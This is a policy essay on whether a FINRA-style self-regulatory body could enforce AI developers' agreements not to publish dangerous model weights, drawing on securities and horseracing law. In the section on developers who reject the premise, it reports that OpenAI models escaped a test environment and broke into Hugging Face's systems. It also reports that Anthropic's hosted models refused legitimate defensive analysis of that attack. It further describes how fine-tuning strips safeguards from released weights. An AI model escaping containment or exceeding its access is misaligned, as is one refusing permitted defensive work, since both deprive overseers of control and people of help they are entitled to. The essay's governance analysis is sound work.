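# Self-regulatory organizations as enforcers of AI weight-release agreements

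## What a weight-release agreement needs from an enforcer

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes binding rules for its members and punishes those who break them. SROs have regulated stockbrokers in the United States for nearly a century. Electricity companies, nuclear operators and chemical makers have set up their own versions, only some of which have legal backing. In 2026 Google and others proposed an SRO for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

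Developers could agree on a weight-release threshold, a level of dangerous capability above which no member would publish a model's weights, and an SRO could enforce it. How hard it would be to enforce depends on what happens once weights are published and on what a company gains by publishing them.

### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing what the model knows. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model or change it through further training, which developers call fine-tuning. An open-weight release puts that file on the internet for anyone to download. People often call this "open source", somewhat loosely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many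 "open" releases leave out the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights are the part that matters for misuse, because they are enough to run and alter the model.

In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to servers it controls. The developer can therefore check who the customers are, filter their requests, close accounts or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging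 Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have rolled back the copies people had already downloaded.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that taking down the download page can make a model much less accessible. But every existing copy keeps working, and its owner can pass it on.

Safeguards are also not reliable once a model's weights are released. Anyone running their own copy can switch off a filter that sits outside the model. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the guardrails deliberately removed appeared after the gpt-oss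 release.

The host of a closed model fixes a fault once for everybody. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes, a fix to an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose is not going to install new ones. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, produced the framework with Z.AI, a company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models. The framework calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

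Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A developer might also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues report experiments in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another, on gpt-oss, in which it did not work. Hacking looks like a harder case, because attack and defence require many of the same skills. If filtering became reliable, it would be fine for a developer to publish a model that filtering had kept below the threshold. Until then, an enforcer cannot make a developer undo the release of dangerous weights in the way it could make a broker repay a cheated client.

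### Why a promise alone would not hold

Publishing weights can be good business because other firms build on the model, and the developer's tools and practices become the standard. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* describes Meta's release of Muse Spark Open, the downloadable version of a model it had kept proprietary since April 2026, as an attempt to catch up in the competition to become the default open model for developers worldwide. A company that withholds its weights may lose that position to a competitor.

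An early, low-stakes case came in July 2025, when OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing. The tests included deliberately training the model to perform malicious tasks and measuring how dangerous it became. Özcan and colleagues write that within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed with open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Both companies may have run tests and been satisfied with the results, but outsiders could not tell.

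A small table with invented numbers shows the structure of the problem. In it, two developers, A and B, each have a model above the threshold. Each score measures how good an outcome is for a developer, counting both its profit and any harm it would itself suffer from a disaster.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A releases** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

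Both developers would rather hold back and get 6 each than release and get 4 each. But if B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back too and 8 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 4 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in either case, and B can reason the same way, so they end up with 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and signing a pledge does not change any of the numbers in the table.

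A penalty changes the payoffs. Let P be what a developer loses if it releases its weights. If its rival holds back, releasing is worth 8 − P and holding back is worth 6, so holding back is better once P is greater than 2. If its rival releases, releasing is worth 4 − P and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better only once P is greater than 4.

With a penalty in between, restraint depends on trust. If P is 3, A will hold back if it expects B to hold back (6 against 5) and release if it expects B to release (1 against 0), so a rumour that B plans to release could end the restraint. Only a penalty above 4 makes restraint the better choice for both developers whatever each expects of the other. The invented numbers reflect a plausible assumption that the temptation to release is stronger after a rival has published, because the danger already exists and the developer can protect only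 its market share.

P is also an expected penalty. If the enforcer punishes only half of all breaches, it has to threaten a penalty above 8 for P to exceed 4. Because publishing weights is a public act, a developer would more likely argue that its model was never above the threshold than try to hide the release.

Enforcement is harder if there is a holdout, meaning a developer that could build such a model but has not joined the agreement. Suppose B is a holdout and publishes, so the penalty does not apply to it. A, a member facing a P of 5, holds back and gets 0, but it could get 4 by resigning and publishing. The penalty for leaving must therefore also exceed 4, or the enforcer needs some way to penalize B.

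Developers would have trouble policing each other without an enforcer. Firms that deal with one another year after year can sometimes do so by answering a breach with a breach, but in this case retaliation would put a second dangerous model on the internet.

### Developers who reject the premise

All of this assumes that both developers prefer joint restraint to joint release. Many developers and researchers do not share that preference, and they have serious reasons. The broadest recent account of those reasons is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement dated 24 July. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to software developer Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

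The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, push down prices for models, chips and cloud services, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because released weights are beyond the developer's control and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they deny that prohibition is the right response. They say that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many outside reviewers find faults one company's staff would miss. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if the world relies on only three or four of them, each is a point of failure.

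Some research into how models work internally requires access to the weights, as Tse and colleagues note. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model.

A recent incident also supports the defensive argument. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's hosted models to investigate, but they refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of Z.AI's open GLM-5.2, which did the job. How far this counts against a threshold depends on where the threshold is set. Hugging Face needed a competent model that would not refuse, but it is unclear whether that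 model had to be more dangerous than those already public. A hosted model with the refusals relaxed for vetted defenders might have served, but Hugging Face would then have had to rely on a closed developer's goodwill while under attack from models that were themselves closed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the statement in a post published by Anthropic. He does not ask for a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disagrees with the statement over whether broad access favours defenders. In biology he fears it favours attackers, since a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and deploy. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness adds risk. This proposal falls short of a weight-release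 agreement but leaves room for one. In a sense the joint statement does too, since its signatories object to "premature restrictions" and do not address what to do about a model that tests show to be dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models, even with safeguards, might enable acute misuse if developers opened them.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. A weight-release threshold is very vulnerable to this objection. A developer that offers only hosted models gives up nothing by promising not to publish weights, so if such developers dominate the SRO, they can vote for a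 rule that burdens only their open rivals.

In the table's terms, an agreement needs developers who rank joint restraint above joint release, at least for some models. A penalty reassures those developers that others will hold back too, but it only coerces a developer who thinks openness is safer at every level of capability. There are some signs that the first group includes open-weight companies. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. DeepSeek announced in December 2026 that it would set criteria for restricting access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). But Beijing was proposing export controls at the time, so it is hard to separate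 the companies' own preferences from state pressure.

### Between a pledge and an agency

A voluntary pledge carries a P of roughly zero, apart from the embarrassment of breaking it. A government agency can carry a large P, but somebody has to create it, staff it and keep its rules current in a field that changes every month. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, argues that Congress is too slow and federal agencies too constrained by recent Supreme Court decisions to do much of this work soon, and that industry bodies will therefore do it. The article describes a range from voluntary codes at the weak end to organizations with enforceable rulebooks and audits at the strong end, which can punish a firm through its membership, certification or market access. SROs belong at the strong end.

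In the fullest version of self-regulation, a government agency, the supervisor, approves the SRO's rules and reviews its penalties. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, people from the industry develop the rules, inspect firms, investigate violations, and discipline or expel members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises their work and keeps authority over the most important decisions.

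AI has the beginnings of an industry body in the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to it, according to an article in Lawfare. The Forum has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight, so a member could escape any penalty by leaving.

Existing SROs differ most in whether a statute backs them. A statute can require firms to join and can make a penalty collectable from a firm that would rather resign than pay. It can also protect members from antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats as the central legal limit on private governance. Competitors who agree to keep a product off the market are doing something close to what antitrust law exists to stop.

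Statutes back FINRA and NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American electricity grid. No statute backs INPO, the nuclear operators' institute; Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme; or the rules for web certificates, the files that let a browser check a website's identity. A self-regulatory body without a statute needs help from someone who can hurt a rule-breaker commercially, such as an insurer, a large customer or a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is a firm whose refusal to deal can shut a rule-breaker out of a market. Browser makers can do this to certificate issuers, and cloud providers or model-hosting sites could perhaps do it to AI developers.

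Five questions, then, for any body that might serve as a model for AI:

1. Who must join? A holdout pays no penalty and raises the temptation for everyone else. Most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes, so compulsory membership for American firms would leave out many of the developers that matter most.
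2. What triggers the rule? It could be an accident, a complaint, a failed inspection or the crossing of a measured line. A weight-release agreement needs a measured line, and Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that nobody had yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.
3. How does anyone notice a breach? For published weights this mostly means establishing what the model can do, preferably before the file is public.
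4. What does a breach cost? The answer has to exceed what the developer gains by publishing, after allowing for the chance that the penalty never arrives, and a fine that is small beside that gain fails the test.
5. Who stands behind the body? Sooner or later a powerful member refuses to comply, and then it matters whether an agency, a court or a gatekeeper is prepared to act against it.

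## FINRA: a securities regulator whose members cannot leave

FINRA's members are broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or on their own account. In 2025 FINRA counted 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives, the licensed people who work for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. A member cannot escape a penalty by resigning, because federal law bars almost all broker-dealers from trading unless they belong to FINRA. The industry started with a voluntary code and took fifty years to reach this requirement.

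### From a voluntary code to compulsory membership

After the crash of 1929, hearings in Congress exposed the New York Stock Exchange's failure to investigate market manipulation. Congress responded in 1934 by requiring stock exchanges to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. The requirement did not cover dealers who traded "over the counter", meaning directly with customers and each other. These dealers had set up a committee in 1933 to publish best practices, and in 1936 they replaced it with another voluntary body. According to the SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, experience with these voluntary bodies convinced both the SEC and leading investment bankers that an association needed legal status to regulate the dealers.

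The U.S. Congress' *Maloney Act* (1938), enacted on 25 June, allowed a dealers' association to register with the SEC if its rules provided for punishing members by expulsion, suspension, fine or censure. Joining was still voluntary, but a dealer who stayed out could lose the discounts that dealers gave one another, because an association could forbid its members to give outsiders better terms than they gave the general public. Competitors who arranged this privately would have risked an antitrust suit. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the registered association.

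The *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975*, enacted on 4 June 1975, aimed in part to make the SEC's authority over SROs uniform. Before then, a new NASD rule took effect after thirty days unless the SEC objected. Afterwards, the SEC had to approve certain rule changes before they took effect.

Congress made membership compulsory on 6 June 1983. *Public Law 98-38* (1983) barred a registered broker-dealer from trading most securities unless it belonged to a registered association or traded only on an exchange of which it was a member. Firms had six months to comply. The law allows a rival association to register, as SEC staff point out in the SEC's *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015), but in practice firms have had only one association to join.

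The law also let the SEC exempt firms from FINRA membership, and the SEC narrowed one of these exemptions in 2023. Only 64 registered firms that belonged to exchanges were outside FINRA that April, according to the SEC estimate in Mondaq's *SEC Significantly Narrows Exemption From FINRA Membership For Proprietary Trading Firms*. But when the SEC narrowed the exemption, its chair, Gary Gensler, complained that some exempt firms had monthly trading volumes worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

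FINRA got its present name in 2007. Until then, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange each had a rulebook and an enforcement staff, and many firms answered to both. The two bodies merged their regulation of member firms on 30 July that year. In October, the SEC (2007) approved a New York Stock Exchange rule requiring the exchange's member firms to join FINRA.

### How a rule gets made

The merger required NASD to change its by-laws, and the change went through the standard procedure for a major rule. FINRA typically consults committees drawn from its member firms, and its board, which includes industry and public representatives, approves a proposal before it goes to the SEC. NASD filed the by-law change on 19 March 2007. According to the SEC's approval order (2007), the agency published the proposal on 26 March and received 80 letters from 72 commenters. NASD replied on 29 May and 16 July.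 The SEC approved the change on 26 July, 129 days after the filing.

Minor or uncontroversial rule changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Thomas suggests that an AI body could update its testing benchmarks this way. Changing the weight-release threshold would presumably take the slower route, and four months is a long time in a field where rivals caught up with gpt-oss in weeks.

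FINRA's rules can also go further than the law. According to the SEC's 2004 review, Congress chose self-regulation partly because an SRO could hold members to "just and equitable principles of trade" and punish conduct that no statute specifically forbids. A weight-release body would need the same power, since publishing a model's weights is generally legal.

### How a member gets punished

A disciplinary case usually starts with an examination, a customer's complaint or a suspicious pattern in trading data. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) records 970 routine examinations chosen by risk and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. If FINRA's staff find a violation, the firm can settle by signing a letter that accepts the penalty. Otherwise FINRA files a formal complaint, and a hearing panel, which can include people from other member firms,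 decides the case. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body. A firm or person that loses there can appeal to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) includes a case that was appealed to the SEC. FINRA's internal appeals body had ruled against Wilson-Davis & Co., a Salt Lake City firm, and two individuals. The firm faced a $490,000 fine, and one of the men faced a $25,000 fine, a six-month suspension from supervisory roles and an order to retake his qualifying exams. He and the firm appealed on 7 August 2025. The decision against the other man became final four days later.

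The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020–2024 with the 2025 annual report, which may count some cases differently. A bar removes someone from the industry, while a suspension is temporary.

| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended | Restitution ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 | $25.2m |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 | $47.0m |
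| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 | $26.2m |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 | $7.5m |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 | $17.1m |

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Over a third came from a single $26 million fine on Robinhood Securities.

Twenty expulsions in six years is very few for an organization with more than 3,000 members, but the threat of expulsion makes the other penalties work. A firm could ignore a fine or a suspension if it could leave and keep its customers. Since 1983 it has had to accept the penalty or close, unless its business fits one of the narrow exceptions. Its managers would also struggle to start again under a new name. The Maloney Act required an association to reject any firm whose partners or officers had caused an earlier expulsion, unless the SEC approved. When FINRA expelled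 Reid & Rudiger, it also barred the firm's cofounders, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*.

Expulsion is so severe that a federal appeals court objected in 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, to FINRA expelling members before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its procedures afterward.

### Is FINRA too soft, too secretive or too governmental?

Critics have long complained that self-regulators are too lenient with the firms that pay for them. The SEC's Special Study of 1961–63 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and that enforcement weakens without vigilant SEC oversight. A 1990s scandal on Nasdaq, the market NASD ran, supported this conclusion. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, and dealers avoided quoting odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. When the SEC brought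 proceedings against NASD in 1996, it was particularly concerned that NASD's regulatory staff were not independent of the market they were supposed to police.

The newer complaints are about large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's charge that FINRA favours brokerages over investors. It also quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but the consulting firm SLCG found that it had not used this power in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that small firms, meanwhile, complain that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back.

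FINRA's defenders point to its governance. The SEC requires a majority of the board to be independent of the industry, and it demanded seats for the public after the odd-eighths affair. Thomas adds that companies influence any regulator, and that an SRO at least moves some of that influence into a formal public process. FINRA says that its operating budget assumes no income from fines and that staff pay does not depend on them. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that FINRA fines firms to raise money, but it does not address Bennett's complaint that the fines are too small.

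FINRA has missed frauds too, most famously Bernard Madoff's, which prompted it to set up an office for whistleblowers. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Oversight of Self Regulation* (1986), an earlier audit by Congress's watchdog, reports that when the SEC checked the self-regulators' inspections, it found hundreds of violations they had missed. The SEC had too few staff to cover everything in its own inspection programme, so its checks had gaps as well.

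Enforcement has also fallen sharply. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015. Brian Rubin, one of the lawyers behind the count, attributes the decline partly to a rising stock market and a shrinking number of firms, and partly to FINRA settling more problems without formal action. These reasons are plausible, but the decline could also mean that FINRA has become more lenient.

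Informal settlements also bear on the charge that SROs are secretive. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece sympathetic to the FINRA model, notes that the outlet had earlier attacked SROs as opaque private bodies exercising government powers. FINRA can reply that the SEC publishes its rule filings and examines its budget and governance, and that anyone can search its formal disciplinary actions online, which is a fair amount of disclosure for a private body. But FINRA acknowledges that its published case numbers leave out many investigations that end informally or with no action, and those are the cases where favouritism would be hardest to spot.

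The Cato Institute has nearly the opposite worry, that an AI self-regulator would come under government control and lose the speed that made self-regulation attractive. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, imagined the exchanges taking the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". In Cato's account, the 1975 amendments and years of informal pressure led the SEC to increasingly determine the rules and review the decisions of a body that was private mainly in name.

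This is partly true, although the change was smaller for brokers than for exchanges. The Maloney Act had already given the SEC power to block or cancel NASD's rules and to reduce excessive penalties. Cato accepts that some of the later expansion was justified, and the odd-eighths affair suggests NASD needed more supervision. FINRA still does most of the daily work. For a weight-release agreement, a dominant supervisor would be tolerable if members obeyed the threshold, but one that took four months over each revision would be a bigger problem.

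### What a weight-release body could borrow

Compulsory membership is the feature of FINRA most worth copying. Congress could forbid companies to sell access to frontier models in the United States unless they belonged to a registered body, just as it forbids brokers to trade outside FINRA. The rule could cover foreign companies that wanted American customers. But a broker needs continuing access to the market to earn anything, while a developer can publish weights from abroad without selling anything to Americans. FINRA has never had to deal with a firm that stayed outside and could cause the same harm without doing business in the United States.

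The timing of enforcement is harder to copy. FINRA mostly acts after misconduct has happened, when an examination or complaint reveals it. This works because most of the harm is financial and FINRA can order the firm to repay. Some of its powers apply in advance. Brokers must pass exams before they can trade for customers. FINRA also reviews the terms on which its members sell new securities to the public, and a member cannot take part in most such offerings until FINRA says it has no objection. FINRA reported 1,209 public offerings under that rule in 2024. A weight-release body would need a similar advance check for its main task, although checking the terms of a share sale is much easier than establishing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

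FINRA also has far better data than an AI body would. It processes an average of 885 billion market events a day, most of them in standard formats that its software can search for signs of manipulation. It also gets repeated chances to catch a dishonest broker. If its checks caught cheating only one time in five, FINRA would still have about an 89% chance of catching a broker who cheated ten times, and it could then stop him from cheating more customers. A weight-release body would get one chance per model. But it would have perhaps a dozen members to watch, by Thomas's estimate, so it could examine each one far more closely than FINRA examines its thousands.

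A self-regulatory body for AI would have few members, which would make expulsion harder to use. When FINRA expels a brokerage firm, its customers can move to one of 3,000 others. Expelling one of a dozen frontier developers could cut off millions of users, and perhaps government departments, from a system they rely on. The developer might therefore doubt that the body would expel it, and the threat can deter it from releasing its weights only if it believes the threat beforehand. FINRA's practice of barring individuals may be easier to adapt, because losing one executive would disrupt customers much less than losing the company.

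An AI self-regulatory body would have so few members that it could also depend on one of them for money. In a 2004 review, the SEC noted that a single firm had generated about 47% of the transaction charges at one small exchange, the NSX, in 2003, and warned that such dependence could weaken enforcement. No broker has that much leverage over FINRA, but the largest AI developers might have it over a body they funded, unless the law fixed their contributions and barred them from withholding payment.

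The SEC's backing would carry over to AI better. Under the Maloney Act, the SEC could expel a member itself, and it could suspend or revoke the association's registration if the association failed to enforce its own rules. A supervisor with those powers could act when an AI self-regulatory body was afraid to.

Appeals would have to work differently for an AI body. The 1938 act suspended any penalty while the SEC reviewed it, which does little damage when the penalty is a fine. But if an appeal suspended an order not to publish weights, the developer could release them immediately and make the appeal pointless. The order would have to stay in force until the supervisor ruled, even though a developer that won its appeal might by then have lost months of sales to a competitor.

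## What US courts allow a private regulator to do

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, US courts do not allow a private body to use government power unless a government agency actually controls how it does so. If an AI self-regulatory body ordered a developer not to publish a model's weights, and the order took effect before any government official had reviewed it, the developer could challenge the order in court on these grounds. The doctrine slows down any body that relies on a statute, which matters a great deal here because the release of weights is irreversible.

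### From coal to the modern test

The doctrine goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most of the miners agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down because it allowed some firms to regulate others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

Congress then tried a different scheme, in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers only helped an agency that made the final decision. Under the resulting test, as Judge Duncan (2026) summarizes it in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a private body may use government power only if it "functions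 subordinately" to an agency. An AI body whose largest members wrote binding rules for their smaller rivals would resemble the first coal scheme unless a supervising agency could overrule them.

The Supreme Court applied the test again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used a private company to help calculate what telecom carriers owed to a fund that subsidizes service for people who lack it. The Court accepted this arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, and had a chance to revise the company's figures before they took effect. A private body that only makes recommendations is therefore legally safe, but FINRA does much more than make recommendations.

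### How FINRA lost the power to expel a firm immediately

FINRA accused the brokerage Alpine Securities of misusing customers' funds, charging unreasonable fees and trading without authorization. In March 2022 it decided to expel the firm, ordered it to pay customers $2.3 million and issued a permanent cease-and-desist order, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra ‘looks forward’ to defending enforcement authority in court*. Alpine appealed within FINRA and kept trading. FINRA's enforcement staff then accused Alpine of violating the cease-and-desist order and sought its immediate expulsion in an expedited proceeding.

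Alpine asked a federal court to stop the proceeding. The court refused, reasoning that FINRA was subordinate enough to the SEC because the agency could review all its decisions, as Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024) recounts. Alpine appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which halted the proceeding in July 2023 while it considered the case.

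On 22 November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed FINRA's decision or Alpine had let the time for seeking review run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024). The court reasoned that because membership is compulsory, expulsion shuts a firm out of the whole industry, and a firm that wins its appeal a year later may have no business left to return to.

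The ruling was narrow. The court found that Alpine would probably win on expulsion, which is enough for a temporary injunction but does not settle the case. It let FINRA continue the expedited proceeding as long as it delayed any expulsion. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) points out that the court did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, had signalled in 2023 that he took those challenges seriously.

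Alpine petitioned the Supreme Court in February 2025. The Court's docket for *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2025) shows that the justices declined on 2 June to hear the case. That refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, so the larger questions about FINRA remain open.

### The horseracing authority

Congress used FINRA's statute as a model when it passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020. The act authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), to write and enforce national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety, and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to supervise it. Opponents have challenged the arrangement in court ever since, and the rulings are the best available guide to how judges would treat a new SRO for AI.

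The first dispute was over HISA's rules. Under the original act, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule was a bad idea. When people in racing objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question HISA's view. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in November 2022 that this put the private body above the agency. Congress responded by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, using wording from the law on the SEC and FINRA. Three appeals courts have since accepted the amended rulemaking system.

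The courts split over enforcement. HISA, mostly through a contractor, can demand records, search premises, impose fines and suspensions, and sue people to force compliance. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the penalty applies in the meantime unless an official agrees to suspend it. Duncan cites a vet who left two buckets of a banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban began. HISA's investigators searched the trailer, and HISA fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

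In the Fifth Circuit's view, agency review at the end of an enforcement action comes too late. Judge Duncan compares HISA to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the police department might review the fines, anyone would say that the club was enforcing the law. Some targets will also settle, and the agency will never review those cases.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio among other states, disagrees. It relies on the FTC's power to review every penalty afresh and on the FTC's new power over the rules. The FTC could, for instance, forbid overbroad demands for records or require HISA to get permission before suing anyone. Duncan replies that an agency cannot use a rule to change the division of powers that Congress wrote into the statute.

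The Sixth Circuit's position is reasonable on fines and searches, because the challengers asked the courts to strike down the enforcement system in all circumstances before seeing how the FTC would use its new powers. The Fifth Circuit's case is strongest on lawsuits, because the act lets HISA sue without giving the FTC any role before or after. The drafters of an AI law don't have to decide which court is right, because Congress could write the supervisor's control over enforcement into the statute.

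The Supreme Court has so far avoided the question. On 30 June 2025, three days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, it set aside the rulings of the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits and told them to reconsider. The Sixth upheld the act again on 17 December 2025, and the Fifth struck down the enforcement provisions again on 11 June 2026. The Eighth, which had earlier sided with the Sixth, had not yet ruled when *Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional* (Thornton, 2026) reported that both sides expected the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

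Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) lists their petition under 29 May. HISA's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026), which accompanied its response, is dated 28 August. HISA is still operating, but an injunction against its enforcement remains in place in Louisiana, according to *HISA Federal Litigation Update* (D'Angelo, 2026).

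### What an AI body could do on its own

No court has ruled on an AI self-regulator, so any design rules must be inferred from cases about the regulation of brokers and horse racing. The rules in the table follow a cautious reading of those cases and are meant to satisfy the Fifth Circuit as well as the more permissive courts.

| Action | When it could take effect |
|---|---|
| Extra testing or closer monitoring | At once, with an appeal to the supervisor |
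| Inspection or demand for records | At once, if the statute lets the supervisor stop it |
| Fine | After the supervisor's review, or once the time to appeal has passed |
| Expulsion from a compulsory body | After the supervisor's review, or once the time to appeal has passed |
| Order not to publish weights | At once, if the supervisor issues it |
| Lawsuit against a member | When the supervisor decides to bring it |

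The D.C. Circuit's ruling requires a wait only for expulsion. Making fines wait too is a precaution against the Fifth Circuit's view and has little downside. A lifetime bar on an executive should probably also wait, since it ends a career much as expulsion ends a business.

The supervisor should also be able to rewrite the body's rules, including the weight-release threshold. Congress gave the FTC this power when it amended the horseracing act, and every appeals court to consider the amended act has accepted it. A power to reject any rule for any reason might be enough, because the Fifth Circuit originally objected that the FTC could not question HISA's choices, but leaving the power to rewrite out of a new statute would be an unnecessary risk.

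A supervisor that can tighten the threshold can also raise it until it covers nothing, and a president who dislikes the agreement could appoint people to do that. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recognizes the danger of a politicized supervisor. He would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. These limits would make sudden changes harder, but a determined administration could still get its way by following the procedure.

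### Why timing matters more before a release

A delay before expulsion matters mainly because it weakens deterrence. It does little extra damage once a developer has published its weights, since even immediate expulsion would not recall them. In the earlier table's invented numbers, a developer whose rival had published gained 4 by publishing too, so a penalty of 5 was enough to restrain it. Suppose the developer discounts a loss by 10% for each year of delay. With a one-year wait, the penalty of 5 counts as 4.5, which is still enough. With a three-year wait, it counts as about 3.6, and the developer publishes.

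So the supervisor would need a deadline for its reviews, but it would not need to hurry. The body could also make up for some delay by adding a fine. Deterrence would suffer more if developers expected the supervisor to reverse many expulsions than if reviews took a few months.

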